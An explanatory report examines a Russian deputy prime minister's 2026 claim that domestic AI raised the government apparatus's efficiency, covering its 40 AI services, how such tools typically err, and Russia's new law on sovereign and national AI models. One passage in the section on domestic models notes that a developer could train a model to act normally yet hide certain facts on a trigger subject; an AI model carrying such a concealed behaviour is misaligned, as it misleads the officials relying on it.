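# The Russian government's claim that domestic AI raised its apparatus's efficiency by double digits

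## What did Grigorenko say, and about which part of the government?

In October 2026 Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, said that artificial intelligence (AI) had made the government apparatus (*apparat pravitelstva*) more efficient, with growth in double digits. Grigorenko heads the apparatus, the central office whose staff prepares documents and meetings for the prime minister and the cabinet. He spoke first at a technology forum in Moscow and again about a week later in an interview with the state news service Vesti. Reports of the two statements differ on how large the gain was and what it applied to, and in the interview he added a condition.

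### Grigorenko and the apparatus

*Григоренко* (2026), in the government's newspaper Российская газета, gives Grigorenko's title as deputy chairman of the government (the formal Russian term for deputy prime minister) and head of the government apparatus. As deputy prime minister, he is responsible for policy, much of it digital. *Dmitry Grigorenko* (2026), a March report by the news agency AK&M, lists his priorities for the year, which include a national project on the "data economy", electronic public services, the MAX messenger and GosTech, a shared platform for state IT systems. The report's English text mistakenly calls him "Prime Minister", a post held by Mikhail Mishustin.

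Grigorenko heads the apparatus, so he was reporting good results from his own staff's use of AI. He is also the minister who promotes AI across the Russian state. These roles don't make his report false, but they mean it isn't an independent assessment.

The apparatus is much smaller than the Russian civil service, though the two are easy to confuse. Ministries, federal agencies and regional administrations have their own staffs, and a gain in the apparatus would tell us little about a tax inspectorate or a benefits office, where the work is different. AK&M's English translation, "Government Staff", could be read as everyone on the state's payroll. Even the Russian IT news site CNews was inconsistent, using "the apparatus of the government" in its headline about the claim but writing about AI in the work of "the government" in the summary underneath. The narrower term is correct. Grigorenko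 gave Vesti no headcount for the apparatus, so it is unclear from his answer whether the gain, whatever its size, concerns hundreds of people or thousands.

### The forum

The first statement came at "Digital Solutions", a forum that Russia's digital ministry holds in Moscow. In 2026 it ran from 6 to 10 October at the National Centre "Russia" (Российская газета, *Форум «Цифровые решения» 2026*, 2026). The ministry told Российская газета that more than 13,000 people had registered by the first morning (*Более 13 тысяч человек зарегистрировались на форум "Цифровые решения"*, 2026). The programme opened with a plenary session at which heads of IT and telecoms companies, officials and business representatives were to present the main results of the past year. Mishustin spoke at the session (ПРАЙМ, *Мишустин выступил на пленарном заседании форума "Цифровые решения"*, 2026).

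This was an occasion for announcing achievements to an audience of managers and officials. According to a newspaper account cited by Ференец (2025), a columnist for a banking magazine, Grigorenko had remarked at the previous edition, in November 2025, that there were too many jackets and ties in the hall and too few young people in trainers.

Grigorenko probably made the efficiency claim on 6 October. CNews published its report at 13:06 on 7 October, while the forum was still running, so he must have spoken on the 6th or by midday on the 7th. *Дмитрий Григоренко* (2026), a CNews article published on 6 October, reports that he was at the forum that day, discussing with Ivan Guz, managing partner of the classified-ads company Avito, whether AI could make online marketplaces unnecessary. He may well have talked about the apparatus in the same session, though that is an inference from the timing.

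### What he claimed, in two versions

The claim appears in CNews' *Дмитрий Григоренко* (2026), published on 7 October. According to the headline, the introduction of AI led to double-digit growth (*dvuznachny rost*) in the apparatus's efficiency. According to the summary, "domestic" models, meaning those from Russian developers, made work faster and reduced labour, and the apparatus created more than 40 separate AI services within a year. In the opening paragraph, CNews reports Grigorenko as saying that AI, which the apparatus began to introduce a year earlier, increased efficiency *v razy* ("several times over").

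Those two descriptions of efficiency can't both be accurate for one quantity measured in one way over one period. Double-digit growth, in Russian as in English, means an increase of 10% to 99%, while growth of several times over means at least a doubling, which is a 100% increase. Either CNews used "efficiency" for two different quantities, or at least one of the descriptions is imprecise.

The interview of 15 October points to the first explanation. Белкин (2026), *В аппарате правительства внедрили десятки ИИ-сервисов для ускорения работы*, a report for Vesti, quotes Grigorenko's words from it directly. He said that he uses AI himself to analyse and to find information across many sources, and that the apparatus has 40 AI services at work. He had insisted on a microphone in his own office that processes meetings and drafts minutes. He said that if all routine operations go through AI, efficiency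 and the speed of decision-making rise several times over, while productivity grows "by double digits".

The claim is that decisions come several times faster and that productivity, meaning output of a given quality per hour worked, grows by 10 to 99 percent. These gains are compatible. Much of the time it takes to reach a decision is spent waiting for somebody to find a precedent, write up a meeting or check a draft. An office could shorten that wait a great deal while saving its staff only a modest share of their working hours.

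Even in this version, it is unclear what Grigorenko meant by "efficiency". Vesti printed the phrase as "efficiency [and] speed of decision-making", using brackets to show that its editors had added the "and". Without it, Grigorenko may have been correcting himself, replacing "efficiency" with the more exact "speed of decision-making". The Russian verb that follows is singular, which fits this reading better, although people sometimes use a singular verb with two subjects in speech. If he was correcting himself, he never said in the interview that efficiency itself had multiplied. The Russian *effektivnost* is also broader than the English "efficiency", because it can also mean effectiveness, or whether the work achieves its purpose.

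Between the forum and the interview, on 8 October, Grigorenko spoke at a different event in Moscow, the II Global Digital Forum. He described AI as a tool with which the state can drive the economy forward and multiply productivity, as quoted in ПРАЙМ's *Вице-премьер Григоренко назвал ИИ инструментом для улучшения экономики* (2026). This remark is easy to confuse with the others, but it concerns AI's potential in the economy at large and is not evidence about the apparatus.

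| Occasion | What grows | By how much | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital Solutions" forum, headline in CNews | Efficiency of the apparatus | Double digits | None in the headline |
| Same forum, opening paragraph in CNews | Efficiency of the apparatus | Several-fold | None in the paragraph |
| II Global Digital Forum, 8 October, in ПРАЙМ | Productivity, in a remark on the economy | Several-fold | None |
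| Interview of 15 October, in Белкин | Efficiency and speed of decisions | Several-fold | All routine operations go through AI |
| Same interview | Productivity | Double digits | All routine operations go through AI |

The interview is the better guide to what Grigorenko meant because it gives his own words. CNews probably used "efficiency" to mean both speed and productivity, which would explain why the headline and the opening paragraph disagree.

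### The condition

The condition "if all routine operations" is demanding. An office that uses AI for its meeting minutes but still registers, routes and checks its papers by hand does not meet it.

Grigorenko's wording leaves unclear whether the apparatus has met this condition. He introduced the sentence with "we see that", as if reporting an observation, and used the plain present tense rather than the Russian form for an unreal condition, which would have implied that the apparatus still falls short. But he did not say that all routine operations there now go through AI, or what share of them does. He may have been describing the whole apparatus as it now works, or just the tasks that AI has taken over, where staff see the gain directly. Or he may have been projecting from those tasks to an office where AI handles all the routine work.

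Grigorenko's remarks at the forum, as quoted by CNews, suggest that the gain applies to particular tasks. He began his remark on practical results with the words "wherever we introduced" AI, which limits the observation to places where the tools are in use. This greatly affects the size of the claim, because a 30% gain on tasks that fill a fifth of the working day is much smaller than a 30% gain for the whole office.

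In the interview, too, Grigorenko described the gain as coming from "artificial intelligence" without saying whose models produced it. The credit to domestic models comes from CNews' summary of the forum speech, though it fits an earlier announcement by his press service that the apparatus had tested Russian AI services, which RT reported in June in *В аппарате правительства протестировали отечественные ИИ-сервисы* (2026).

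### Less labour, not lower wages

Alongside faster work, the CNews summary lists a reduction in *trudozatraty*, a word likely to mislead anyone who reads the claim in translation. It means labour input, the working time a task takes, which Russian planners count in person-hours or person-days. Because the word combines *trud* (labour) and *zatraty* (expenditures), a hurried translator or a translation program may well render it as "labour costs". In English, lower labour costs mean a smaller wage bill, for which Russian has other expressions, such as *fond oplaty truda* (the pay fund).

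Suppose an official needs an hour to write up a meeting, but only twenty minutes to correct a draft that a program has made from the recording. The labour input (*trudozatraty*) for that task has fallen by two thirds, but the official's salary is the same. The ministry of finance would see a saving only if the apparatus then employed fewer people or paid for less overtime, and the term *trudozatraty* doesn't refer to either.

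"Less labour input" at the forum and "productivity" in the interview may therefore describe the same gain. If staff spend fewer hours on each document and the documents are as good as before, output per hour has gone up. But if minutes are drafted quickly and misreport who agreed to what, somebody will lose time later, and a count of drafting hours would not include that time.

### What is missing from the claim

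Grigorenko gave no percentage in the interview, and CNews put none in its headline, summary or opening paragraph. The phrases "double-digit growth" and "by double digits" don't include the word "percent", though readers will assume it. They could describe a 12% gain, which would be a useful improvement in office software, or a 90% gain, which would nearly double what each hour of work produces.

The baseline is also missing. CNews' account implies a comparison with the apparatus before AI arrived, around the autumn of 2025. But over a year, an office's workload and staff also change, and managers simplify procedures. Comparing staff who had the tools with similar staff who didn't, over the same months, would separate the effect of AI from these other changes. Grigorenko mentioned no such comparison to Vesti.

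Grigorenko also did not say what period the figure covered. The apparatus began with a pilot, and in July he was still talking about extending the services to the whole staff, as Кашеварова (2026) reported in *Григоренко рассказал, что в аппарате правительства РФ внедряют 40 сервисов с ИИ*. An average over the full year would therefore mix months when few people had the tools with months when many did. A figure for September alone could be higher, or it could be lower because staff were still learning to use the tools.

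Drafting minutes is the only office task Grigorenko described concretely in the interview. He said he uses AI himself for analysis and finding information. He grouped the rest under "routine operations", without saying which operations these were or how much staff time they take.

Finally, Grigorenko did not say how the gain was measured. "We see" and "people see the results" suggest an impression, though they may rest on a measurement. It could be a log of how long documents take, a count of papers per employee, or a survey in which staff estimate the time they save, and these can give very different answers for the same office. On 30 September, a week before the forum, Grigorenko himself praised Russia's planned national AI programme because its measurable indicators would shift attention from the number of AI projects to their real effect, Российская газета reported. Those indicators cover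 2027 to 2030, so they cannot supply a figure for the apparatus's first year with AI.

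## What do the 40 AI services do?

An AI service is a software tool that uses an AI model for one office task, such as drafting minutes or checking a draft regulation. Grigorenko says the government apparatus has 40 of them. He and his press service have described only about half a dozen tasks, most in a few words. These are common tasks for office AI, so it is still possible to explain how such tools usually work, what staff have to check and where errors come from.

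### From the pilot to "they work"

The rollout began with a pilot around autumn 2025, according to CNews. On 16 June 2026 Grigorenko's press service announced that testing of Russian AI services had ended successfully and that every unit of the apparatus would now get them, RT reported. The press service said the AI had helped check draft documents for excessive requirements, summarise court practice, and predict disagreements between ministries. RT's account contains no error rates or timings to support the press service's claim of success.

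On 7 July, Grigorenko told Vesti, "We are introducing 40 services", and added that he tests them personally, according to Кашеварова. The business daily Ведомости (2026) ran the headline *Правительство будет использовать 40 ИИ-сервисов* ("The government will use 40 AI services"). By 15 October, he was saying that the services were in place and that "they work", as Белкин reported.

The efficiency claim at the October forum came about 16 weeks after the decision to extend the services, and 13 weeks after Grigorenko described the extension as still under way. Units outside the pilot had used the tools for less than four months by then, and probably much less, because the apparatus couldn't have introduced 40 new programs everywhere on one day. If anyone did measure the gain, the result probably reflects mostly the pilot units' experience.

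The number of services hardly changed between July and October, although CNews reported "more than 40" from the forum. The apparatus seems to have worked through a fixed list. But the number doesn't show how much staff use the services. A tool that two lawyers open once a month counts the same as one that drafts the minutes of every meeting. It is also unclear what counts as a separate service. CNews calls them *samostoyatelnye* ("standalone"), which suggests separate programs, but many offices build such tools by giving one AI model different instructions for each job, and 40 sets of instructions could be counted as 40 services.

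### Checking drafts for excessive requirements

Ministries send draft decrees and bills to the apparatus, whose staff read them before they reach the cabinet. An excessive requirement is a duty that a draft places on businesses or citizens without good reason. A decree might make cafés file a paper certificate that the tax service already holds electronically.

Neither the June announcement nor Grigorenko's interviews describe how the apparatus built its own tool. Software for this job generally splits a draft into clauses and uses a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to label each one by what it does, such as imposing a duty, defining a term or setting a deadline for an agency. For each clause that imposes a duty, the program then looks for an existing rule that imposes the same duty, or applies criteria written by lawyers. The official gets a list of suspect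 clauses with reasons.

Whether a requirement is excessive depends on its purpose, which may not be clear from the wording of the clause. For example, a second inspection of a gas boiler looks like duplication, but it may exist because the first one often misses leaks. So someone who knows the field has to judge each flagged clause.

The clauses that the tool did not flag are more of a problem. Suppose a draft widens the definition of a "hazardous facility". Thousands of firms acquire new duties, but a program that looks for duties may miss the change because no clause in the draft tells anyone to do anything. An official who trusts the list will skim or skip the unflagged clauses, which accounts for most of the time saved but also lets missed requirements through.

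Other parts of the Russian government are working on similar tools, separate from the apparatus's own service. In April, justice minister Konstantin Chuychenko said his ministry was testing AI for the legal and anti-corruption review of regulations issued by ministries and agencies, and was drawing up requirements for such tools. He said the decision stays with the lawyer. The legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported his remarks in *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения*. In October, Irina Okladnikova, then a candidate for deputy prime minister, said a newly approved government plan includes AI in regulatory impact assessment, which estimates what a proposed rule will cost the people who must follow it. The parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета (2026), reported this in *Окладникова рассказала о перспективах применения ИИ для оценки воздействия законов*.

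### Summarising court practice

"Court practice" (*sudebnaya praktika*) is the Russian term for the body of court decisions on a question. An official preparing a change to a licensing rule will want to know how judges have interpreted the current wording, and finding this out by hand can take days.

The usual technique is to retrieve relevant passages and then summarise them. In advance, the software splits every decision in its database into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the official types a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the passages with the closest lists. It then sends those passages to a large language model with an instruction to answer from them and cite the decisions. This works much better than asking the model alone, because a model without the documents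 sometimes produces convincing references to cases that never existed.

Errors can enter at either stage. The search may miss a decision that uses unusual vocabulary, or return one that a higher court has since overturned. If the database holds 300 decisions on the licensing rule and the search returns 20, a claim in the summary that courts usually side with the business describes only those 20, which may not resemble the other 280. The summary can also present a party's argument as the court's finding, because Russian judgments normally set out both sides' positions at length before the conclusion.

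A careful lawyer will therefore open each cited decision, confirm that it exists and still stands, and read the part the summary relies on. The lawyer should also search separately for decisions that reach the opposite conclusion. This is still quicker than starting from nothing, but it saves less time than the summary's speed would suggest.

### Predicting disagreements between ministries

Before a draft reaches the cabinet, the ministries it affects have to approve it, and they often object. The finance ministry may dispute the cost, or two ministries may each want control of the same register. Settling these disputes takes letters and meetings, so an early warning would be valuable. Of the three tasks in the June announcement, warning of objections is the most closely tied to a central government office's work and probably the hardest to do well.

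A tool of this kind generally relies on past cases. Developers can train a model on old drafts and the ministries' comments on them, so that it estimates how likely each ministry is to object to a new draft. Alternatively, the software can retrieve a ministry's earlier opinions on similar subjects and use a large language model to check whether the new draft conflicts with them. Both methods produce a probability or a warning, and staff have to decide what to do with it.

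An invented example shows why that decision isn't simple. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts will meet a serious objection, and the tool correctly flags 16 of them but also wrongly flags 16 of the 80 harmless drafts. It has caught 80% of the drafts that will meet serious objections and missed four, but half of its 32 warnings are false alarms. If staff call a meeting for every warning, they will hold 16 unnecessary meetings.

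The tool's predictions can also be correct but useless. For example, an experienced official already knows that the finance ministry objects to anything expensive. Past letters are also a poor guide once a ministry has a new minister, or when nobody put the real objection in writing.

It is also hard to measure how well such a tool performs in daily use. If drafters respond to a warning by removing the disputed clause, no objection comes, and the warning looks like a mistake. A cleaner test is to run the tool on old drafts that were not in its training data and whose outcomes are known. RT's report of the June announcement doesn't mention whether the pilot included such a test.

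### Searching and analysing data

Grigorenko is most enthusiastic about this use. In October he said that nothing available today does it more effectively or conveniently than AI. In July he had argued that people, however clever, can no longer process as much information as AI can.

Search is probably one of the 40 services, though his October answer leaves some doubt. He first described his own habits ("I turn to artificial intelligence, I won't argue") and only then what "we" use at work. But Belkin's summary in Vesti connects the remark with the government's work, and the July interview also supports that reading.

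For documents, the services use the retrieval and summarising already described for court decisions. For figures in tables, a model usually translates the official's question into a short piece of code called a database query, which ordinary software runs to return the number. The arithmetic is then reliable, but the query may not match the question. An official who asks how many people a state programme employs could get the number of posts, last year's figure, or a total that leaves out part-time staff.

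This is more likely when the data comes from "different sources", as Grigorenko put it, because two ministries may count the same thing by different rules. A program can add their figures without showing that anything is wrong, so the person who puts the number in a briefing has to trace it back to each source and check what that source counts and for which period.

### One meeting, from the microphone to the minutes

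The microphone in Grigorenko's office supplies the recordings for draft minutes. In July he also said that staff can now get *spravki*, short briefing notes, by pressing a button.

In a hypothetical meeting in that office, officials from the finance, economy and digital ministries discuss a draft decree on subsidies for software companies. The digital ministry promises a revised text by 15 November, the finance ministry objects to the total sum, and the chair says, "Let's come back to that." A typical system would handle the meeting like this.

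1. The microphone records the discussion, and speech recognition software turns the sound into text. It chooses the words that best fit both the sound and the words around them. Rare names and abbreviations suffer most, because a common word that sounds similar often fits better. Russian numbers can cause trouble as well: *pyatnadtsat* (15) and *pyatdesyat* (50) are easy to confuse in fast speech.

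2. The software separates the speakers by grouping stretches of speech that have the same voice. It then needs voice samples, or a person's help, to put names to the voices. With one microphone for a whole room this is difficult, since some people sit far away and people interrupt each other. A mistake here could credit the finance ministry's objection to the economy ministry.

3. A large language model converts the transcript into draft minutes. It drops the small talk and lists who attended, what they decided, who must do what, and by when. This step involves the most interpretation. "Let's come back to that" might turn into "agreed to review the sum", or into nothing at all.

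4. An official who was at the meeting checks the draft. Names, numbers and deadlines need comparing with the recording. So does every line that begins "decided", because a proposal that somebody made and the chair ignored can look very much like a decision in a transcript.

5. The chair approves the minutes. They now bind the people named in them, and the apparatus can hold the digital ministry to its date.

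Grigorenko's phrase "draft minutes" implies that somebody still approves the text, but not how carefully anyone checks it first. A reader can immediately spot an impossible deadline, such as 50 November. A missing objection is harder to notice because the text can read well without it. The official must remember the objection or listen to the recording again, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

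A mistake takes much more work to fix after approval. If the minutes wrongly record that the finance ministry accepted the subsidy, its officials will write to complain, somebody will have to find the recording, and the chair may have to issue a correction.

### Changing the procedures

Grigorenko raised this problem himself in an interview on 8 July, which Мамров (2026) reported for Vesti in *Григоренко: донастройка процессов внедрения ИИ требует правильного восприятия*. Speaking about meeting minutes, he said that someone used to take notes and write them up, but now a document appears at the press of a button. He asked who is responsible if the AI makes a mistake or fails to record something. He did not answer the question, saying only that internal procedures change and that people must be ready for it.

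In November, Vladimir Kochetkov, who heads the justice ministry department that registers ministries' regulations, suggested to a seminar of government lawyers that each employee could become a sort of small boss of AI agents, RAPSI reported. He also said the law already holds officials responsible for their decisions, including those they make with the help of AI. An official who signs a document is therefore responsible for it even if software drafted it, but the office still has to decide who checks the draft, what they check it against, and how long they get.

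In the same July interview, Grigorenko warned that it is an illusion to expect a finished service to simply work once it is delivered. He said the procedures around it need adjusting, which takes time. A day earlier he had said that the technology also forces changes in organisational structure. He gave no examples, but a unit whose junior lawyers used to collect the court decisions would need fewer people for that and more for checking once software does the collecting.

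He also thinks staff need to be prepared psychologically so that they aren't afraid to use the tools. They have some reason to be nervous, since RT's report of the June announcement also noted that President Vladimir Putin had said AI might replace junior and mid-level employees. Grigorenko has taken a softer line. According to a Vesti headline of 8 April, he described AI as a helper that will not replace people. In July he said that the truth lies somewhere between AI as a miracle cure and AI as a threat to people's jobs, and that people should try it, as Теляшев (2026) reported in *Вице-премьер Григоренко об искусственном интеллекте*.

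These remarks are more cautious than the October ones. They make the efficiency claim more plausible in one respect, because an office that redesigns its work around a tool usually gets more from it than one that just installs it. But they also make it harder to attribute the gain to AI, since dropping an approval step saves time with or without it.

### Proactive services, and tools for the rest of the state

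The apparatus is also working on "proactive" AI, which will help staff "unnoticed", according to CNews' summary of Grigorenko's forum speech. The tools described so far mostly start when somebody asks a question or presses a button. A proactive tool generally starts by itself. For instance, when a draft decree arrives, it might look up the relevant court decisions and attach a summary before anyone opens the file.

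Grigorenko has described a similar ambition for Gosuslugi, the portal where Russians apply for public services. Vesti asked him in September whether the portal would soon guess citizens' thoughts, and he said it was heading that way. Кондратьева (2026) reported in *Григоренко заявил, что "Госуслуги" идут к тому, чтобы угадывать мысли граждан* that the portal already combines 15 to 17 services into one "life situation", and that AI would tailor the result to the individual.

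AI help that nobody notices is convenient, but it makes checking harder. Unless the software clearly labels its summaries, an official who finds one attached to a file without having asked for it may think a colleague wrote it.

The government plans to extend AI tools well beyond its apparatus. At the October forum, Prime Minister Mishustin said that federal, regional and municipal bodies should get access to domestic AI tools as "turnkey" services through the shared GosTech platform, according to CNews. For example, a small town could then use a tool for sorting citizens' letters without hiring developers to build one.

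D-Economy, a Russian site on the digital economy, described an earlier plan with a similar aim in an undated notice, *В России разрабатывают платформу типовых ИИ-решений для внедрения в региональное управление*. A commission of the State Council, which advises the president, agreed at a meeting with Grigorenko to develop a platform of standard AI tools for regional governments. Some regions already use AI in health care, utilities and public services, and developers would turn the best of these tools into versions any region could adopt.

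Mishustin and Grigorenko are closer than the word "turnkey" suggests. It sounds like the illusion Grigorenko warned about in July, but Mishustin also said that spreading AI widely means rebuilding the state's own processes. A shared platform can supply the software, but each government body would still have to rebuild its own procedures, and most have fewer people to do it than the prime minister's central office.

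## Which AI models count as domestic, and how good are they?

When Grigorenko credited AI in October 2026 with the apparatus's gain, "domestic model" was an everyday term for any model from a Russian developer. A law that President Putin signed in July creates two stricter categories, "sovereign" and "national", but no model can hold either status before 1 March 2027. Until then, a company can call its model domestic whether it trained it from scratch or adapted a Chinese one. Several of the best-known Russian models are adapted from Chinese ones.

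### Sovereign and national models

Grigorenko's office explained the two categories on 25 June, when the government sent its AI bill to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. A sovereign model had to be developed entirely in Russia. A national model could contain open-source parts if a Russian developer determined its essential characteristics. Both had to store and process their data in Russia, as Капранов (2026) reported in *Григоренко: Правительство предложило критерии национального и суверенного ИИ*.

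The Duma held the first reading on 7 July and the other two the next day, after substantial changes to the text. The final law covers "large foundation models", which are programs with at least a billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) that can do many tasks and serve as a base for other software. The table combines the conditions in RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) with those in *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group.

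| Condition | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company under Russian control | The same |
| Data | Russian-owned data centres in Russia answer the requests and store the data | The same |
| Content | Passes an official check against Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values" | The same |
| Development | The Russian company carries out every stage and can repeat the whole process, including training | The Russian company determines and modifies the essential characteristics, such as structure, software and adjustable parameters |
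| Foreign parts | None | Allowed under an open licence, including another foundation model |

"Russian control" means that the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen with no other citizenship holds more than half the votes in the company.

The requirement to repeat the whole process rules out building on another developer's model. Companies that publish their models generally release the finished parameters but not the training data. A Russian developer that starts from such a model can't repeat the first and largest part of its training, however much Russian text the developer adds later.

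Neither summary mentions where the chips must come from. Digital minister Maksut Shadaev has described a sovereign model as one built entirely on domestic technology, according to SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026). If that includes hardware, probably no Russian model would qualify. The conditions in the table apply to the developer, the process and the data centre, so a company could apparently train a sovereign model on American chips.

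The rules for national status were still in draft in August. Officials and companies were discussing a requirement that the developer own exclusive rights to the model's architecture and to the code for training and running it, according to Sostav's *Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям* (2026), which drew on the newspaper Kommersant. People in the industry estimated that about 90% of Russian AI developers would not qualify. A strict version of the rule would conflict with the law's permission to use foreign models, because nobody can own exclusive rights to an architecture that a Chinese company has published openly. The final rule may cover only what the Russian developer has changed.

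### No duty on state bodies yet

The law lets the government define cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed, but it doesn't itself require a ministry or the apparatus to use a Russian model. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas this power is meant for.

Mishustin said on 6 October that the government would define these areas. According to ПРАЙМ's *Правительство определит сферы применения суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026), only sovereign models would be allowed there, which would exclude every model with a foreign base. According to the summary of Парламентская газета's *Кабмин определит случаи для использования только суверенных моделей ИИ* (2026), "sovereign or national" models would be allowed, which matches the law.

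The question was still open on 26 November. SecurityLab reported that Shadaev's ministry wanted to require sovereign and national models, with some exceptions, in public administration, education, health care and critical infrastructure. The ministry also proposed letting organisations that use a sovereign model run an open foreign one alongside it. Some participants in the government's discussions wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted to keep the option of training a free model further. Shadaev expected developers to register at least two sovereign models and a larger number of national ones in spring 2027.

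Even a strict rule would probably not apply to the apparatus's current tools for years. Information systems that already use large foundation models are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia, according to RAPSI. A service running on a Chinese model in a Moscow data centre could therefore continue for almost six years after Grigorenko's claim.

### A Russian model with a Chinese base

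Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, has a model called Alice AI that is only partly Russian. It began as Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) quotes Yandex's documentation acknowledging this.

Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, or weights, and run it on their own computers. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has to learn grammar, facts and reasoning from an enormous amount of text, which takes most of the computing power. Yandex instead continued training from Alibaba's finished weights. A developer doing this usually trains the model on text in its own language, then on examples of good answers, and then by giving higher scores to better answers. Each stage changes the weights, so the result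 can behave quite differently from the original, especially in Russian.

Yandex says that starting from Qwen cut the time for a full training cycle to roughly a tenth, which is a very good reason for a company short of chips to do it.

It also leaves Yandex with a good deal of independence. Alibaba can't switch off a copy that runs on Yandex's servers or read what users type into it, and Yandex can keep changing the model as it likes. But Yandex can't rebuild the base or fully inspect the material Alibaba trained it on. If Alibaba stopped publishing strong models, Yandex would have to find another base or pay for all the training itself. Shadaev has said that programmers can read and rework the code of open-source software, whereas part of an open AI model, or of the information about it, stays closed.

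Alice AI could therefore never be sovereign under the law, though it might become national. Other Russian models are in the same position. bne IntelliNews reported that Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian news outlet in exile, tested the main ones and concluded that all but one were built on Qwen. T-Pro 2.0, from T-Bank, and Cotype, from the mobile operator MTS, each started from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

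The exception is GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber. Its developers have acknowledged that a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, "inspired" it. A company that borrows ideas from a published design is less dependent than one that borrows the weights, because it has to train the model itself and can do so again. GigaChat is therefore the most obvious candidate for sovereign status, but it didn't have it in autumn 2026 either.

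### Whose models does the apparatus use?

Neither Grigorenko nor his press service named the models or their suppliers in the statements that RT, Vesti and CNews reported. Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's models are the main candidates because the two companies are the biggest domestic AI developers. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch Group and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT industry, has complained that the AI law will cement a monopoly of these two. But their size isn't evidence that the prime minister's staff use their models.

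The official wording doesn't rule out foreign models. The June announcement was about Russian AI *services*, while CNews credited domestic *models* in October. A Russian contractor could write a program for checking draft decrees and run it on an unmodified copy of Qwen. The service would then be Russian even though the model was Chinese, and the officials using it might not know.

The 40 services don't necessarily share one model. The microphone in Grigorenko's office depends first on speech recognition, which is often done by a small specialised model. Such a model may have fewer than a billion parameters and does only one task, so it would probably fall outside the law's categories. Whether the AI counts as domestic might differ between the transcript and the minutes written from it.

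### The case for domestic models

An official who pastes a draft decree into ChatGPT sends it to a foreign company. Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), which regulates information security, responded to that risk in a letter of 31 July 2023. According to *Безопасный ИИ в Республике Татарстан*, a set of undated slides from Tatarstan, a region on the Volga, the letter recommended that state bodies ban civil servants from using AI, "for example ChatGPT", when working with documents and systems, block AI chatbots on office computers, and tell staff about the risks.

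As summarised there, the advice names ChatGPT only as an example, so it would also cover a Russian chatbot on the public internet. The same slides present Tatarstan's own AI tool for officials, which suggests that regional authorities reconciled the advice with their interest in AI by keeping staff away from public chatbots and giving them a service the region controlled.

Three years later there was still no general ban. On 16 August 2026 Andrei Svintsov, deputy chair of the Duma's committee on information policy, said that officials and deputies faced "no restrictions" on using AI. He expected that to change in sensitive areas, where civil servants would work only with vetted models, as Крюков (2026) reported in *Депутат Свинцов рассказал, какие модели ИИ смогут использовать чиновники*. Svintsov said the Duma, the defence ministry and the finance ministry would need closed models, most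 likely cut off from the open internet. He thought the risks there would be minimal. This was one deputy's forecast and created no rule. His statement that there were no restrictions is compatible with FSTEC's letter, which was a recommendation to employers rather than a legal restriction.

The need to keep data in Russia is a strong reason to run AI on Russian servers, but a weaker reason to use a model of Russian origin. A copy of Alibaba's Qwen on a closed government network sends nothing to Alibaba, so an office that cares only about leaks could use the best open-weight model available, whoever made it.

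Origin matters more for what a model might have learned. A developer could train a model to behave normally in most situations but leave out certain facts when a particular subject comes up. Later training by a Russian company might not remove this behavior, and inspectors would struggle to find it among billions of parameters. If a developer can document and repeat the whole training process, inspectors at least have something to examine. Kasperskaya, however, wrote that the law contains no safeguards for the trustworthiness and security of AI.

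Supply is another concern, since Russian companies have learned from the sanctions on chips that foreign suppliers can disappear. A foreign online service could cut off the apparatus overnight. A downloaded model would keep working, but the apparatus may never get the next version.

Shadaev also argues that Russian developers need customers and income to improve their models, and that compulsory state use would supply both. Grigorenko similarly said, when Putin signed the law, that the government wanted to support Russian AI and encourage its use in critically important fields. This may be sensible industrial policy, but the benefit goes to the developers, and if their models are weaker, the officials who have to use them will spend more time correcting drafts.

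### Do Russian models beat foreign ones?

On 24 September, Grigorenko told Vesti that Russian models compete with foreign ones and win "in certain areas", and he cited their use by more than half of Russians as evidence of their quality. As quoted in Аль-Юсифи (2026), *Григоренко заявил, что более половины россиян используют отечественные ИИ модели*, he did not name the areas, the foreign models or any test.

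Popularity is poor evidence of quality because people tend to use the assistant that is already in their search engine or phone, works well in Russian and doesn't need a foreign bank card. We could infer quality only from the choices of users who had easy access to both domestic and foreign models.

Still, "in certain areas" is a modest claim and may well be true. A model with a lot of extra training on Russian text could handle the abbreviations and stock phrases of official Russian better than a stronger foreign model. If that model were Alice AI, though, Alibaba would deserve part of the credit.

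The evidence on general ability points the other way. According to bne IntelliNews, GigaChat performed worse than the Qwen-based Russian models in Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests and failed some fairly basic tasks. This is only limited evidence, because the account gives neither the number of tasks nor the scoring, and a few failures can make almost any model look bad.

Shadaev's remarks in November carry more weight, because his ministry promotes Russian AI and he has no reason to understate its quality. He said that large companies point to free open models that are sometimes more capable than the Russian ones, and he didn't dispute it. The magazine Profile tagged its report of his remarks, *Шадаев* (2026), with "frontier models" and "a lag of 6–8 months". It is unclear who made that estimate or how, but it suggests that Russian models trail the leading ones. Grigorenko may also be right,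 because a model that is six months behind overall can still be better at a few things.

A proper test would give the same Russian-language tasks to GigaChat, Alice AI and the leading foreign models, and have people grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. To test the models for the apparatus, the tasks should be real government work, such as summarising a set of court decisions. Shadaev's proposal to let state bodies run an open foreign model next to a sovereign one could produce this kind of comparison. He argued for it partly on the grounds that equal access to the same tasks would show where open models do better.

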